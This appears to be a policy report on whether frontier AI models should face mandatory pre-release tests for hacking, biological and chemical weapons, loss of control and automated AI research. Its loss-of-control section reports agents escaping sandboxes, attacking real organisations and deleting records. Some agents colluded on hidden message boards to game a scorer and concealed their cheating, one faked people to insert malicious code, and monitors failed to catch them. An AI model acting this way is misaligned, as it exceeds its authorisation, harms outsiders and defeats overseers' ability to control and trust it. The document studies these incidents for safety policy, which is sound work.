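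The evidence of marginal risk is good but incomplete. Attacks have become faster and cheaper and require less skill. However, AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker, so a controlled trial with novices and professionals would fill the largest gap. The evidence that this capability can be measured before release is stronger. Its tests are closer to the real activity than those for any other dangerous ability, although testers must keep replacing them and add live defenders.

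A bad result can also lead to useful action, as Glasswing showed, if the developer still controls the model. Once an open-weight model is public, officials can only warn people. The last criterion, that no later intervention works as well, is only partly met. Patching, monitoring and rapid response all prevent harm after release, and they would be necessary even if the tests were perfect, but they can't give defenders the new model before attackers get it.

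Taken together, the evidence justifies a mandatory test for the most capable models, with staged access and proven safeguards as the normal response to a bad result. It does not justify an indefinite ban, which would deprive defenders of the model while criminals used a slightly older one from abroad.

With their safeguards off, two models could take over a protected network. If every new frontier model can soon do the same, officials will learn nothing new from a capability test, and the test will have to change. They will then learn more by switching the safeguards back on and measuring how long a determined attacker needs to get round them, as the spies did in 2025 by lying about who they were.

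## Does the evidence justify mandatory tests for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons?

Criminals have already used AI to break into computers. No comparable biological attack had happened by February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The case for testing in biology therefore depends on experiments and on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

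### A trial in a real laboratory

In the best experiment so far, run in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

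Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the results are largely inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Suppose the true rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it. On average, three people would succeed without AI and six with it, but by chance the results could be five without AI and four with it. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

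The trial rules out a very large effect for these models and users. If AI had raised the success rate to 25%, we would expect about 19 of the 77 users to finish. Only four did, which would be almost impossible at that rate.

AI probably helped beginners a little. Because completion rates were low, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than one they had. But the group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members learned to keep human cells growing, against 55.3% of the other group.

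The result surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with a record of accuracy to predict it. Their median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people gain through practice rather than reading. If beginners failed because they lacked it, better chatbots may not help them much, but if they failed because the chatbots gave bad advice, the next models could change the result.

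In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at how people chose materials for one of the tasks, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people with AI had asked for the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the problem was their lab work. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and then used them. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The 29 may also have been more careful than the other participants, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

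They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and at RAND. SecureBio has also published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that basic laboratory skills take weeks to learn while expert judgement takes years, and that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But after up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, 93% of the internet-only group could not complete the core tasks.

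No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public. The closest is a study in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI developer Reflection had novices write a plan for reconstructing a virus using either its new model or Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small, that one participant was an outlier, and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. A study with these limits can't rule out that the models help. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

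### Much better results on paper

AI does far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with AI scored only about half as high as the models alone. That gap could close even if the models stopped improving, as people learn to use AI or as it needs less direction.

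*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, including getting a DNA order past the checks that sellers use to catch dangerous orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

Trials with people show the same trend. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI and RAND each found no significant benefit from AI in written exercises about biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53. A 2026 study found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because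 the tasks differ. Still, the benefit in written and computer-based tasks was hard to find in 2024 and is now large. Nobody has repeated the laboratory trial to see whether the benefit has grown there too.

### Beginners and experts need different tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken precautions without waiting for that trial. OpenAI has treated its most capable models as "High" in biology since July 2025, meaning that they might give real help to people with basic training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic has a similar threshold called CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed CB-1, and that it treats Mythos 5 as if it had. These precautionary ratings show that the companies can no longer rule out the danger, but they don't show that it exists.

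Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and expert users. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short because it is weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of making a new biological weapon.

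According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model that materially improves an expert team's chances would arguably have met that threshold. Anthropic describes the change in wording as a clarification, and it may be one. But a developer that writes its own threshold can reword it just as its models get close, which is a good reason for a regulator to write it instead.

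Anthropic's most worrying evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate. Six pairs is also a very small sample, and nobody grew plants to test the designs. If the result holds up, though, AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge in people who are already good scientists.

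A trial like the one in 2025 would not detect whether AI helps experts working on something new. Researchers can test beginners on a known procedure, which lets them define success in advance, and can recruit a control group from local universities. With experts, there is no established procedure to follow, success is hard to define, and there are few people to recruit. A realistic experiment might itself be dangerous. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder to run and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

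The same relative gain also adds different amounts of risk for the two groups. In a hypothetical case, AI raises a lone beginner's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, and a skilled team's chance from 30% to 40%. The team's gain adds over a thousand times as much risk per attempt, even though the beginner's chance rose tenfold and the team's by only a third. Chan and colleagues therefore want testers to report results separately for each kind of user.

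### Few attempts, enormous harm

Biological attacks are rare. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term survival, told Transformer that most people have no wish to commit one, and that the few who do seldom have the skill or resources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give people who already have the motive the skill they lack, and that one of them will eventually use it.

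Laboratory trials are badly suited to measuring how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate epidemic. Suppose 100 people a year try to start one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1% a year. If AI made each attempt five times as likely to work, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.5%, but a trial with 153 participants could not detect the change in each person's chance from 1 to 5 in 100,000. Researchers have to measure success at easier tasks and guess how well it predicts success at starting an epidemic.

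Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to make that guess. The median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people, or does at least $1 trillion in damage, at 0.3%. Learning the trial's result lowered the median to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the outbreak would cost $1 trillion, an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk adds $4 billion to the expected loss each year. The earlier worked example assumed that tests and false alarms cost $75 million per model. At that rate, testing ten models a year would cost $750 million, so the tests would have to prevent about a fifth of the added loss to cover their cost.

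That seems possible, but the forecasts are very uncertain. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The definition also includes accidental leaks from laboratories, which testing AI models would do little to prevent.

Biology differs from hacking in how slowly people can respond to a threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a government relying only on approvals before release would have to hold models back for long periods while it developed vaccines and stockpiled protective equipment. The problem is worse with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

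There is little evidence of intent to build these weapons. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* cites Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI systems. The report as a whole supports that claim, but its biological cases do not establish that anyone was trying to build a weapon. In those cases, researchers had tried to use the models for work with both peaceful and harmful applications, which Anthropic says are often hard to tell apart.

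### Would it be better to screen DNA orders?

Critics of the severity argument reply that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and patience, and Hong and colleagues supplied the first two to everyone in their trial. These critics argue that if materials and equipment are the bottleneck, governments should control those.

The most promising place to stop a biological attack is the sale of synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a molecule that can multiply in a living system. A seller can check each order against known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the attacker has used, including a foreign one or none. The signatories of a 2026 open letter cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026)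 want to make this screening and record-keeping compulsory.

Screening has gaps, however. Much of the software looks for sequences similar to known threats, so it may miss one that does the same job but looks different, and AI is getting better at designing those. Some laboratories can now make DNA on their own benchtop machines instead of ordering it. An employee with legitimate access to pathogens may not need to buy anything.

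Compulsory screening of DNA orders would probably prevent more harm than testing models, but each makes the other more useful. The same applies to network security and cyber tests. Tests of a model's ability to get round screening, like those Liu and colleagues ran, show sellers when their software needs an upgrade. RAND, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, thinks no single safeguard is enough and would combine restricted access to models with screening, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

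A test of frontier models would also miss much of the AI that biologists use. One survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. It examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A law that defines frontier models by computing power or revenue would exclude most of these specialised tools. Using them once required expertise, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that general-purpose agents can increasingly operate some of them for the user, and that the agents let experts try far more designs than before. Testers should therefore give a frontier model access to such tools and measure what they can do together.

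### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

Laws often put these weapons in one phrase with biological ones, although they have different bottlenecks.

A chemical does not reproduce, so killing more people takes more of it, and an attacker has to obtain ingredients, scale up production and spread the product. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 suggest that AI helps with the planning. Expert chemists rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating in biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with the model produced better results than three with only the internet, but three people are far too few for a control group. The model made arithmetic errors, presented invented figures as confidently as real ones, and could not solve the problems of scaling up. Some of its plans relied on gaps in the rules on who may buy which chemicals, and governments can close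 those gaps directly.

There is almost no public evidence about how much AI helps with nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to building one is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. A model might still help a state that already has the material, but only a classified test could show whether it does. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests using the Energy Department's secure facilities for such tests until CAISI has its own.

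A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Its main effect is contamination. The hard part is obtaining the material rather than knowing how to use it, so AI probably adds little to the risk.

| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Yes, because a pathogen can spread worldwide | Severe, but limited by the quantity released | Extreme | Usually much smaller |
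| The model adds risk | Large gains on paper, none yet shown in a laboratory | Some signs from small trials | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Testers can measure it before release | Quick tests yes, laboratory trials no | Partly | Only in classified settings | Perhaps, but with little to find |
| A bad result leads to useful action | Filters and vetted access | Filters and vetted access | Filters and a warning to the government | Very little |
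| No later control works as well | Mostly, because screening has gaps and vaccines are slow | Partly | No, control of nuclear material matters more | No, control of radioactive material matters more |

Radiological weapons don't need a mandatory test. The American AI Security Act names them and leaves out nuclear weapons, which is the wrong way round. For nuclear weapons, the evidence supports a short classified check whose results go to the government, but not a power to block releases. Chemical weapons are a closer case. They should be tested mainly because adding them takes little extra work, since the same testers and filters can handle both chemistry and biology.

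Tests for help with biological weapons should be mandatory, even though the evidence that AI helps is weaker than for hacking. Models now do the difficult computer-based steps better than most experts, which meets part of the minimum standard for an irreversible hazard. Their ability to help with the laboratory steps remains unproven. This evidence justifies requiring tests and safeguards, but not banning a model because of a high score on a written test, which nearly every frontier model would now get.

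Anthropic's response to its own results shows what safeguards might look like. The public version of the model passes advanced biology questions to a less capable model, and vetted researchers can apply for the full version. Anthropic admits that it made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and some people working on vaccines will be turned away.

The test needs two parts, because a good laboratory trial can't fit into the 30 days before a release. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. METR proposes running quick tests on every model and a laboratory trial about twice a year, covering several models at once. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little for companies of this size. A developer that still controls its model can respond to a bad result by tightening the filters a few months late, but an open-weight model would need its trial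 before release. If two or three more trials with much better models found no more help than the first one did, the government should let developers loosen the filters.

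## Should loss of control and automated AI research be tested before release?

Tests for help with hacking or weapons measure what a malicious person could do with a model, but in a loss of control the AI system's own actions cause the harm, even without a malicious person. Proposed lists of hazards differ most on this one. The EU's code of practice, the FRONTIER Act and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill include it, while the American AI Security Act and the tests under Trump's June order do not. Britain's Prime Minister said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

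Automated AI research, in which models help build better models, appears on fewer lists. It is closely related to loss of control because faster development leaves people less time to find and correct a model's dangerous behaviour.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, or "sandbox",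 had shared an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

According to Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, it started when one agent concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and set up the message board. Within hours, other agents had found a general way to cheat, but they worried that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for it. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

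On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a testing partner's setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records.

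The AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month. *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

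AISI then reproduced this kind of attack in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. GPT-6 Astra went outside the scope of the test and planted malicious code in other people's software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article also reports that an OpenAI agent had broken into a real Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, which the prime minister confirmed in September.

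### Poor containment or bad behaviour?

People explain these incidents in two ways, which lead to different predictions. Some think the models pursued a goal by means nobody authorised. Others think the tests were badly built and that ordinary security would fix them.

| Question | If poor containment is the main cause | If the models' behaviour is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Do different models act alike in the same faulty test? | Mostly | No |
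| Do agents stay in bounds if they can solve the task fairly? | Yes | Not always |
| Do clear instructions keep them in bounds? | Yes | Not always |
| Do they stop when they see signs that a target is real? | Yes | Not always |
| Do they cross boundaries outside hacking tests? | Rarely | Yes |

There is good evidence that containment was poor. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve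 the task within the rules. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Better security makes testing safer. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests, published in December, without internet access (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). As a result, a setup mistake in those tests gave the models extra access only inside the simulated network.

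However, poor containment does not explain why some models behaved so much worse than others. By AISI's figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents reused. But Anthropic found a similar pattern in a simulated exercise it built, which could only be solved by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%.

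Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The effect of clear instructions is harder to judge. AISI had not specifically told its agents to leave real people alone, but according to OpenAI, the prompt did identify the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. In the later simulation, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

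Signs that a target was real stopped some models but not Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during AISI's test, the model reasoned that the public site it was using was "genuinely real", but still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its own incident, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

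The behaviour also appeared in ordinary software work. When given engineering tasks that it could not complete inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried.

The evidence does not show that any of these models had ambitions of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their cheating, but they did so for a test score, and Greenblatt thinks they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted. Whether models have their own ambitions matters a great deal for predicting whether AI will try to seize power, but an agent that deletes a company's records does much the same harm with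 or without them.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the behaviour comes from flawed training. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means cheating for a high score. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models did. If flawed training produces the behaviour, developers can reduce it, and the better results of Mythos 5.1 suggest that they already have.

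Both explanations are therefore partly right. Proper isolation would have prevented most of the harm, and the models' training helps explain which of them exploited the lack of isolation. But isolation will get harder as models become better at hacking. OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though the company had tried to keep them off it.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic has changed its interpretation of its incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have relied on the model's stated beliefs. METR has an agreement to investigate independently.

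### Harm before release

A test before release can't prevent harm that occurs earlier, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025, a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. Testing at release suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. But a powerful model can endanger the public before release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues goals that nobody intended, which can happen even during training.

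Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A developer can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but as long as the developer keeps the weights, someone may steal them.

The 2026 incidents are strong evidence for METR's third route. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A law that required tests only before release would not have covered the research model. OpenAI has also said that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards.

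Even a check before internal use may miss the worst behaviour because it comes too early. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it gave more of its staff access to Mythos Preview as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while the company was monitoring the model during long tasks on real networks (Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). The institute concludes that release tests are still necessary, but control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

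Arithmetic supports the institute. Suppose a model crosses a boundary once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a company that monitors a million tasks a day will see about 100 cases daily. A test with no failures in 100 runs shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3%.

METR called pre-release tests crucial for stopping outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or weapons, but argued that other measures were more neglected. It recommended testing models before widespread internal use, protecting their weights better, monitoring internal use, and publicly disclosing dangerous capabilities.

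OpenAI already runs some checks during development, which shows that they are practical, at least for a company that can choose its own. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company uses it internally, and monitoring of all the model's activity during internal use. OpenAI also paused a large training run until new security requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August.

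### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and tests can be easy to recognise. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures.

The usual fear is that a model will behave well when tested and badly afterwards. The 2026 incidents suggest that a model may also behave badly when it thinks it is being tested, since Mythos 5 justified harmful actions by saying that nothing around it was real. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every model that took a severely harmful action had first said that the situation was fake in some way. Sometimes a model accepted that the computer systems were real but said that the people were bots.

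An examiner therefore can't tell whether a test overstates or understates the danger. The 82% may be too high for the real world, both because Anthropic's models were right that the exercise was a simulation and because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation, so its belief that it was in a test did not make outsiders safe.

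Examiners can try to learn more from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. But Anthropic tested one kind of monitor that reads this reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without detection, but OpenAI did not report that the model does this unprompted.

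Anthropic's audit before release gave no warning of behaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, but it has since added one. AISI likewise thinks past incidents are a valuable source of tests, but that finding new kinds of failure remains an "urgent and open technical question".

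Different tests can also produce opposite results for the same model. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. AISI found that Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may be correct, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much better at hacking. A regulator who required only one of these tests would have judged Astra safer or more dangerous than Sol depending on which test it chose.

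### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Developers' measures of automated research include asking staff how much faster they work with AI and tracking how quickly benchmark scores rise from one model to the next. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company's benchmark index suggests that its models are improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

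The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. It also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR treated polls of staff as very weak evidence, because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

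The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

If the estimate is right, progress is now about twice as fast as before, so a regulator who takes 30 days to examine a model would fall behind by what used to be about two months of development.

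No independent data series tracks this acceleration over time or across companies. Most of the data exist only inside the companies, which decide who may see them. METR's assessment covers one company at one time and uses that company's own version of a benchmark index. Results also depend heavily on whether unreleased models are included. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, the safety document published with that model, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

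Outsiders can't check METR's work either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the findings harder to verify. He defends the decision in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing the evidence could worsen the problem it describes, but Anthropic could still give the evidence to a government body in confidence.

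Access matters because METR and Anthropic read the evidence differently. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that they appeared to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An earlier METR review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's document, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic requested no redactions that time, but a regulator should not depend on a company making that choice.

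### Which checks, and when?

Loss of control meets the first criterion, severity, only because of the harm it could do in the future. The harm so far has been modest and mostly repairable. But agents have attacked real organisations for days, and two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have taken over a protected network in a simulation. A model that did both, and that its operators could not stop, might do irreversible damage. There is therefore some evidence for the threat, although nobody has shown a model evading its operators' control for long.

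The second criterion, marginal risk, is easier to meet for loss of control than for weapons, because a terrorist might succeed without a chatbot, whereas an attack that an agent starts and nobody wanted would have had no attacker without the model.

Measurement before release is the weak point. Tests can rank models, as the gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 suggests, but they can't yet predict how often a model will cross a boundary in real use. No one has a defensible pass mark. Mythos 5 would have exceeded a 50% limit in Anthropic's exercise, but there is no evidence that a model at 33% is safe.

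Developers can act on a bad result by repairing the training, restricting the tools an agent can use, or delaying the product. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of this kind of behaviour.

The fifth criterion is whether a later intervention would work as well as a test before release, but for this hazard an earlier one often works better. The main legal duty should therefore apply during development. Before a company lets a new model work widely on its internal systems, it should test whether the model respects boundaries, isolate it from outside networks, and monitor it with tools that can block an action as it happens. The company should also report serious incidents to the government. The same isolation and monitoring rules should apply to outside testers, since one contractor built all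 four exercises in Anthropic's incidents, and AISI's own test targeted real people.

A release test is still useful because the final version may differ from the one that staff used, and customers will give it tasks and access that the company did not. The developer should repeat the boundary tests and submit the results with its record of incidents from internal use. That record is probably better evidence than any staged exercise. Because the tests have no reliable pass mark, a poor result should normally lead to conditions such as continued monitoring, which OpenAI already applies whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. The release test matters much more for an open-weight model because the developer can't monitor the model after release.

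Automated AI research needs a different rule, because a test of the finished model would provide little evidence of how much it had accelerated the company's work, and blocking its release would not stop the company from using it internally. Large developers should instead report the same measurements every few months, including figures for unreleased models, to an official body that can check the underlying data. The evidence doesn't yet justify an automatic limit on the pace of research, but a company that reports a sharp acceleration should have to strengthen its security and monitoring before it continues. The government would learn of the change without having to wait for the company to volunteer the information.

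## Do persuasion, discrimination, fraud and psychological harm belong in a test before release?

Advocates of a short list usually leave these hazards off it, along with AI-made sexual images of real people and of children. They give three different reasons, which people often run together:

- Nobody has shown that the harm happens.
- The harm happens, but a test before release can't measure it.
- Testers can measure it, but it isn't grave enough to block a release.

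Each reason calls for a different response. If the harm is unproven, the government should collect evidence. If a release test can't measure it, somebody has to examine the product in use. If testers can measure it but a ban would be excessive, the law can still require the developer to run the test and fix the fault.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Discrimination | Fraud | Sexual images | Harm to vulnerable users |
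|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Unproven on a large scale | Serious for individuals, spread over many people | Serious, mostly financial | Serious for victims and hard to undo | Possibly fatal |
| The model adds risk | Yes, in experiments | Depends on the human it replaces | Yes, by replacing human labour | Yes, by making images quick and easy | Unclear |
| Testers can measure it before release | Yes, but slowly | Only partly | Poorly | Mostly, and cheaply | Only partly |
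| A bad result leads to useful action | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| No later control works as well | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Best reason to leave it off the list | Unproven | Hard to measure before release | Hard to measure before release | Not grave enough to block a whole model | Hard to measure before release |

### Better than debating champions

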